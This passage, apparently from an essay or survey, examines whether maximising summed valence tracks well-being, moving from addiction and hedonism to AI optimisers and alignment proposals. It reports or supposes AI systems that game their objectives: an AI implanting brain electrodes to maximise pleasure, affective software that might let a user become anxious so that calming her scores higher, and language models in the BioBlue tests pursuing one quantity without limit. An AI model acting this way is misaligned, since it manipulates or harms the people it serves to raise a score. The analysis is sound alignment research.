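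An agent may also fail to learn from harm. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2021), in *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder*, gave 44 people with stimulant use disorder and 41 others a task that measured learning from reward and from punishment separately. The stimulant users learned less well from negative feedback. If a drug's harms barely change its estimated value, the user's total for the drug will be too high. But the comparison doesn't show whether the drug caused the difference or people who learn this way are more likely to become addicted.

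According to Robinson and Berridge, the main problem in addiction is excessive wanting. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and this can last for years. Pleasure doesn't increase along with the wanting. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

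Some Parkinson's medicines provide strong evidence that dopamine can produce wanting by itself. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients take far more of their dopamine medication than prescribed, but they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

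Experimenters have even made rats seek something painful. They stimulated the amygdala, a brain region, whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave mild shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats returned to it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued only the reward that had been paired with it. The rats' attraction to the rod is hard to explain as a sum of pleasures, because the stimulation did not make them like things more and the shocks still hurt.

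Keramati and colleagues could explain some of the same behaviour by a raised set point. Their simulated rats remained needy after five weeks of reduced access, which could account for relapse long after withdrawal has passed. But relapse after years is easier to explain by lasting changes in wanting. Robinson and Berridge also object that most people take drugs in binges, not continuously for six hours a day. Rats allowed to take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them showed more addiction-like behaviour than rats given six continuous hours of access.

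Both teams doubt that habit is the main explanation. Addicted people have to find money, locate a seller and deal with unexpected obstacles, which takes planning. Keramati and colleagues add that rats acting purely from habit would keep pressing after they had taken enough and then stop for too long, whereas real rats press at a regular rhythm.

A researcher could help distinguish the three explanations by asking people how much pleasure they expect from a drug and from the alternatives, then recording how much they feel. If their forecasts are accurate and they choose whatever offers the most total pleasure, they are following a sum. If they expect more pleasure than they get, or give too little weight to what comes later, the error is in their estimates or discounting. If they correctly expect little pleasure and take the drug anyway, they want it without liking it much.

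The remedy depends on why the agent harms itself. A ceiling or a minimum could protect an agent that adds up its pleasures accurately. An agent with faulty estimates needs better estimates first, because a minimum based on a wrong estimate of thirst will also be wrong. Changing how pleasures combine would not have kept the rats away from the shock rod, because they got no pleasure from it.

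## Would maximising a sum of valence promote wellbeing?

An agent could estimate its feelings accurately, stay alive and still maximise the wrong thing. A theorist who recommends maximising total valence must also assume that the total measures how well someone's life goes, and that the number an optimiser uses stays close to that total even as the optimiser pushes the number up. Critics of hedonism attack the first assumption, but the second can fail even if hedonism is true. Even if both hold, a person may have duties that conflict with her own wellbeing.

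### The hedonist's argument

Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, divides hedonism about well-being into three claims:

1. Pleasure is good in itself for whoever feels it, pain is bad in itself, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone.
2. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity and duration.
3. The value of a life is the sum of the values of the pleasures and pains in it.

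Someone could accept the first claim, about what counts, and reject the third, about how to combine it.

Heathwood suggests testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it without its usual effects. Winning the lottery seems worthless if the winner immediately loses every penny, and so does a dental check-up for someone with no teeth. Hedonists think every good except pleasure would seem worthless under this test. But to many people, knowledge and friendship seem worth having even when they bring no pleasure. Hedonists reply that these things bring pleasure so reliably that we mistake a means for an end. They add that evolution may have encouraged the mistake, since an animal that valued survival for its own sake might survive better than one that valued it only for future pleasure. Heathwood says hedonists owe evidence for this explanation. It could also undermine their own view,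 because evolution presumably gave us the conviction that pleasure is good as well.

A second argument starts from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If an event never affects your experience, it is hard to see how it could benefit or harm you. This suggests that only experiences matter in themselves, as hedonism implies.

Historically, the most popular argument was that people want only pleasure for its own sake, so only pleasure is good for them. Heathwood counters that he wants the human species to continue after his death, although he doesn't expect to be around to enjoy it. The argument also needs the premise that only what people want for its own sake is good for them. That premise comes from a rival theory, which says that well-being consists in getting what you want.

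### A perfect imitation of a life

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users completely convincing experiences of any life they like. In Heathwood's version, kidnappers connect a sleeping woman called Nora to the machine for the rest of her life. It gives her exactly the experiences she would have had anyway. She seems to climb Everest and play board games with her friends, but she does neither. Her valence total is the same as it would have been without the machine, so hedonism implies that the kidnappers did her no harm.

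Heathwood is "of two minds" about this. He agrees that Nora's life lacks achievement and friendship, but he is less sure that it lacks well-being, since people can care about things other than their own interests. This is a hedonist's best reply, because it explains why the case is disturbing without changing the theory. But it implies that a kidnapping that took away all of Nora's friends was no worse for her than an ordinary night's sleep.

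Another reply keeps pleasure as the only good but gives some pleasures more weight. Fred Feldman describes a theory on which a pleasure taken in something real is worth ten times as much as an equal pleasure taken in something unreal (reported in Pallies 2025, *Hedonic Subjectivism*). Nora's real life would then be worth ten times her life on the machine. But wellbeing on this theory is still a weighted sum, so a machine that gave her eleven times as much pleasure would be better for her than her real life.

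Summing valence causes a separate problem when a life is very long. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life with very little consciousness and a slight excess of pleasure over pain at each moment. Suppose the oyster's valence is +0.001 an hour, day and night, while a person averages +1 an hour for sixteen waking hours a day over eighty years. The person's total is 467,200. The oyster gains 8.76 a year, so its total exceeds the person's after about 53,000 years.

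As Heathwood points out, this is a problem for anyone who thinks pleasure has some value and more of it is better, even if they count other goods too. One response is to judge well-being by how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole. But such judgements are open to the same biases as memories of cold water, and animals and small children never make them.

### What do different pleasures have in common?

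Adding up valence also requires it to be one kind of thing. Heathwood lists the pleasures of getting some writing done, solving a stubborn crossword clue, biting into a cold plum and having a foot massage. No single sensation seems common to all four. Pleasantness also doesn't seem to be a dimension of experiences in the way that loudness is a dimension of sounds. Two sounds that are otherwise exactly alike must be equally loud, but two people might get exactly the same taste from an olive and only one of them enjoy it.

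Heathwood prefers the view that a sensation is pleasant when the person having it likes it or wants to be having it. This accounts for the variety among pleasures and is compatible with the evidence that many pleasures share a brain circuit. An additive hedonist who accepts this view must add up the strengths of attitudes. She still needs a unit for that strength, and must accept that one way to increase a person's total is to change what the person likes.

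The attitude theory may also turn hedonism into a theory about desire. Heathwood holds that being pleased that something is the case amounts to wanting it to be so and believing that it is. If that is right, a theory that adds up such pleasures is adding up desires that people believe are satisfied. Heathwood quotes a formula for happiness by the philosopher Wayne Davis, which does this explicitly. For every proposition a person is thinking about, Davis multiplies how strongly they believe it by how strongly they desire it, then adds the results. A student who is 50% sure she has passed an exam, and wants this with a strength of 8, gets 0.5 × 8 = 4 from the thought. If a friend lies and convinces her completely that she passed, she gets 8, whatever her actual mark.

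### When the object of a pleasure counts

Pallies combines feeling and attitude in a way that avoids this result. He argues that if you are disposed to take pleasure in something, that thing itself is good for you, in addition to the pleasure. Likewise, anything you are disposed to take displeasure in is bad for you. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, so if solar flares caused you pleasure without your having any idea of them, they would not count as good for you.

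He illustrates the view with three violinists at a party who are too absorbed in playing to notice whether anyone is listening, and who never find out. Newbie would be thrilled to have an attentive audience but expects to be ignored. Diva takes attention for granted and would be mortified to be ignored. Paycheck just wants to be paid. Pallies thinks that if the guests are listening, this is very good for Newbie, and that if they are not, it is very bad for Diva. In each case, he thinks it makes little difference to the other two.

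Suppose Newbie gets 3 units of pleasure from imagining a rapt audience, and actually having one is worth another 4 to her. Her evening is worth 7 if the guests listen and 3 if they don't, but her feelings total 3 either way. An optimiser that counted only feelings would score both evenings the same. The same reasoning explains what Nora loses, since her life on the machine lacks the friends and the mountain she takes pleasure in. But to calculate a total on this view, we would need to know how much a pleasure's object is worth relative to the pleasure, and I see no way to work that out from the pleasure itself.

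Some philosophers think that valuing something is enough to make it good for you, even if it gives you no pleasure. Pallies answers with the example of Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents always told her that this was better than walking through the city. She believes them and values the walks, but gets no pleasure of any kind from them. If she gradually stopped valuing them, she would seem to lose nothing. Eva is a convenient example for Pallies, because she adopted her parents' opinion without thinking about it, and someone who had worked out for herself what she valued would be a harder case.

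Pallies also thinks that wanting something without liking it does not make it good for a person. He imagines an addict with an unlimited supply of a drug and a button on the wrist that releases it. The addict regularly gets an urge and presses the button, but feels neither pleasure from the drug nor distress at lacking it. Pallies finds it implausible that this person is better off than someone with no urges and no drug. I think he is right, and the case counts heavily against using motivational value as the target. An optimiser with that target could benefit people, by its own measure, just by giving them urges and then satisfying them.

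The hardest case for Pallies comes from David Chalmers, who imagines conscious "Vulcans" that never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant but still want to advance science and help others. Chalmers thinks their lives can go well or badly for them. Pallies replies that a being might also hunt for rare flowers with great skill while its experience was like placidly watching a film, and nobody would say it cared about the flowers. He asks what a Vulcan's experience contains that this being's lacks. The question is fair, and it shifts the burden of proof to Chalmers, but it doesn't prove that pleasure is the missing ingredient.

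### Raising the number without helping the person

Whichever theory is correct, an optimiser usually works with an estimate of wellbeing, and one way to raise that estimate is to change feelings directly. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI tasked with maximising human pleasure that puts electrodes in people's brains. Balduzzi's wirehead did something similar to itself. A hedonist can object to the electrodes only if they lead to less pleasure later or leave other people worse off, not merely because they bypass ordinary life.

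A second way is to lower people's expectations, which raises the total if happiness is a prediction error.

The third way, changing the measurement, is a problem for both hedonists and their critics. The patients who had a longer colonoscopy remembered it as less unpleasant, although their total pain was about the same. A hospital that aimed for good ratings could therefore raise them without reducing anyone's pain.

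Even unintentional measurement errors become dangerous when an optimiser chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose one plan would give a person 5 units of wellbeing and is estimated correctly, while another would give her 3 but is estimated 4 too high. The scores are 5 and 7, so the optimiser picks the worse plan. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one with a large error in its favour. This can happen even when estimates are accurate on average, because the optimiser acts on the highest one.

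### When "well-being" is the name of a reward

In some artificial agents, words such as "discomfort" and "well-being" refer only to a number in the training procedure. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes an agent that tracks internal variables, including one called stress, and compares them with their ideal levels. The agent's "discomfort" is half the squared distance between the two. If stress is at 4, its ideal level is 1, and every other variable is at its ideal level, the discomfort is ½ × 3² = 4.5. The agent is meant to reduce it by learning faster and correcting the behaviour that caused the stress. A programmer could also reduce it to zero by changing the ideal stress level to 4.

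In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built agents whose "well-being" diverged from their success. Each agent spent 5,000 steps on a grid of 49 squares, one of which held food. The food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that it was in "pain". Its well-being was a weighted sum of rewards minus that probability multiplied by another weight. "Normal" and "chronic" agents used different rules for estimating the probability. For each type of agent, the researchers searched for the weights and learning settings that got it the most food.

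In the simplest version, the only reward was for being on the food square.

| Agent | Well-being at each step | Steps on food | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pain | 0.1 × food − 1.0 × pain | 3,102 | about +40 |
| Chronic pain | 0.7 × food − 0.9 × pain | 4,142 | about −600 |

The totals in the last column follow from the published settings. A chronic agent cannot learn from its observations whether it is in pain, so its estimate stays at about 0.78 whatever happens. Its well-being is therefore 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 on the food square and −0.7 everywhere else. Petrowski and Gašić report the same pattern in agents that also compared rewards with their expectations. The chronic agent found more food than the normal one, but its cumulative well-being was negative throughout its life.

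They compare this to people with chronic pain and to addicts who seek relief. The comparison may be a useful model of behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the chronic agent suffered. Its "pain" is a constant penalty, which probably helped because it made familiar actions look worse and encouraged the agent to try new ones. Adding 0.7 to every step would bring its total to about +2,900 without changing which route to the food was best.

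### Limits on repeated acts

Henry and colleagues want to use a model of human feelings to stop an AI from overdoing things. Their standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. They call their method hormetic alignment, after hormesis, in which a small dose of something helps and a large dose harms.

They treat each paperclip as a dose that sets off an opponent process in the people it is for, with a brief pleasure and a longer opposing reaction that builds up if the doses come too quickly. At a steady rate of f paperclips a minute, the net feeling settles at

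net = a² / (1 + a²) − 3b² / (K² + b²)

where a = 50f and b = 250f. These stand for the accumulated traces of the pleasure and of the opposing reaction. The trace of the opposing reaction clears five times more slowly, so it builds up to five times the level. K is the level at which the opposing reaction reaches half its maximum strength.

The example is an office of ten people who need 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour. With K at 12.4, the formula gives these results.

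| Paperclips per hour | Pleasure | Opposing reaction | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.86 | 1.51 | −0.65 |

The best rate is 0.9 paperclips an hour (0.015 a minute). Above 1.5 an hour (0.025 a minute), the result is worse than with no paperclips. In a second example, the office occasionally needs a batch all at once. The best batch is 5 paperclips, and the total benefit falls to zero at about 12.

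Henry and colleagues chose the target first and then adjusted K until the curve peaked there, so the peak is not evidence of how many paperclips an office needs. The result is also sensitive to K. They list K as 9.2 for the steady rate and 12.4 for the batch, but only 12.4 reproduces their steady-rate results, so they seem to have swapped the two. With K at 9.2, the limit would drop from 1.5 paperclips an hour to about 0.5. Some other settings produce no limit. If the opposing reaction could never exceed 0.5, for instance, the net feeling would approach 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 at very high rates, and the AI would never have a reason to stop.

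The modelled valence in this proposal is meant to represent how people would feel about the AI's actions, but nobody measured those feelings, and the AI itself feels nothing. Henry and colleagues suggest that people supply the settings for a few simple behaviours and that the AI estimate the settings for new behaviours from similar ones. They acknowledge that two almost identical acts may differ greatly in context. Sending a colleague a daily reminder resembles sending her a daily threat, but it is never acceptable to send a threat.

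They also suggest a way to handle feelings that can't be compared, such as satisfaction and anxiety. The AI would calculate a separate limit for each and obey the lowest. If satisfaction allowed 1.5 paperclips an hour and anxiety about clutter allowed 1, it would stop at 1. This lets the AI decide when to stop without comparing the two feelings, but it would still have to compare them to choose between making paperclips and doing something else.

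### Weighting a person's needs

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, propose software that responds to users' emotions in ways that serve their long-term well-being. They argue that momentary pleasure is a poor target because a gambler, for example, may enjoy the excitement for years while losing money, friends and a career.

Their software would earn rewards for meeting the user's needs, with a different weight for each level of need. Distant goals that bring lasting satisfaction, such as developing a skill, would normally get more weight than immediate comfort. When the user was highly aroused, for example by anxiety, the weight would shift towards her immediate needs. The software would learn by practising on simulated people, built from real people's records of their own feelings, goals and actions.

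Suppose a student is struggling with her thesis. Helping her continue would advance her long-term goals by 4 but reduce her immediate comfort by 1, while distracting her with a game would increase her comfort by 3 and leave her goals unaffected. With weights of 2 for long-term goals and 1 for comfort, the thesis scores 8 − 1 = 7 and the game scores 3. If she becomes so anxious that the weight on comfort rises to 5, the thesis scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the game scores 15. Switching to the game seems sensible if she is having a panic attack. But calming her now adds five times as much to the score as it did before, so software that could influence her mood might learn to let her become anxious first. The designers would need to subtract enough for the anxiety that letting it develop would not raise the total score.

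Yin and colleagues have not built the system, and they describe their aim as clarifying challenges and directions. In their plan, the user feels the valence, the software infers it from her words, face and behaviour, and the software's own reward is just a number. They want to combine hedonism with the view that well-being consists in developing one's potential, and they leave it to psychologists to establish whether lasting satisfaction is better for people in the long run. Setting the weights would therefore mean assuming an answer to a question they leave open.

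### Can language models balance two needs?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would look after several needs or pursue one without limit. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 turns per attempt. After every turn, the model saw the new levels and its rewards.

In one task, the models had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and both mostly succeeded. In another, they chose how much to add to each of two such quantities, and the rewards penalised having too much of either as heavily as having too little. Both models often did well at first and then kept adding to one of the quantities. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, then 25 to a quantity that was already about 300 above its target. By the 99th turn it was adding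 325, and the quantity was almost 11,000 too high.

A third task had no upper targets. The model could harvest up to 10 units a turn, divided between two goods, and each further unit of a good was worth less than the last. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by harvesting 3 units of the first good and 7 of the second, but from the eleventh turn it harvested 10 units of the first good and none of the second, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the two goods helped a lot, though some attempts still failed. In the remaining task, where the model had to harvest food no faster than it grew back, one model harvested too much and the other too little.

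Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may train language models on plain sums of several objectives, which give a model no reason to balance them. This could help explain the third task. A plain sum is 1,230 for both the lopsided harvest and an even split of 615 each. Adding logarithms instead favours the even split, by 12.8 to 12.0, on the same principle as soft maximin.

It doesn't explain the task with two targets. There the rewards fell as a quantity moved past its target, so a model that maximised even a plain sum of them would have stopped. The models failed to maximise the total they were given. The researchers also suggest that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own recent answers, which fits better, since adding 15, 20 and 25 is an easy pattern to continue.

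The published tables show selected failures and give no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a later account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also softens one finding, saying that the models neglected the second target only "sometimes". Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the results may not apply to current systems.

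The numbers in these tasks were targets and rewards with a biological theme. They did not model anyone's feelings, and nothing in the tasks was felt. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) applies the same theme to agents that move around a grid. Pihlakas and colleagues also plan a test with goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. Ten left shoes and two right ones add up to twelve shoes but make only two pairs, so their usefulness depends on the smaller number.

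### Who sets the weights?

When an optimiser acts for somebody else, the weights come from whoever builds or runs it. Petrowski and Gašić chose their weights by how much food their agents found. Henry and colleagues designed a tool that limits how much harmful or polarising content a recommendation system shows, and either the user or the platform's administrators could adjust its settings. Users and administrators may want different settings, since a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to allow more of this content than its users would.

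Measurements of valence can also reflect somebody's outlook. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller for language-model agents that uses a single Claude model to score the intensity and valence of what is happening. Its designers acknowledge that these scores might reflect one company's way of appraising emotions, in which case the whole system would be tuned to that company's view.

Suppose the walker in the hills has a guide on her phone that predicts her feelings and adds up their valences. It uses the valences in the first table but counts the feeling in her foot twice. Going on to the village then scores −5 and stopping at the shelter scores −4, so the guide recommends stopping. She could object for several reasons.

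She might say that the guide has misjudged her foot, which will hurt at −1 over the next hour, not −3. This is a factual correction, and it changes the scores to −1 for going on and −4 for stopping. She might accept the −3 but reject the double weight. A better sensor could not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much her foot should matter compared with her supper. She might point out that the guide left out a friend who is waiting in the village. Or she might reject adding altogether, because she never risks an injury for comfort, or because she set out to finish the walk and wants to do so however it feels.

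To make any of these objections, she needs to see the separate predictions and weights as well as the final advice. Henry and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that people can inspect the curve for each behaviour. Being able to change the weights herself would help her even more. If the guide instead learned the weights from how often she followed its advice, they could seem right for her simply because she was too tired to argue.
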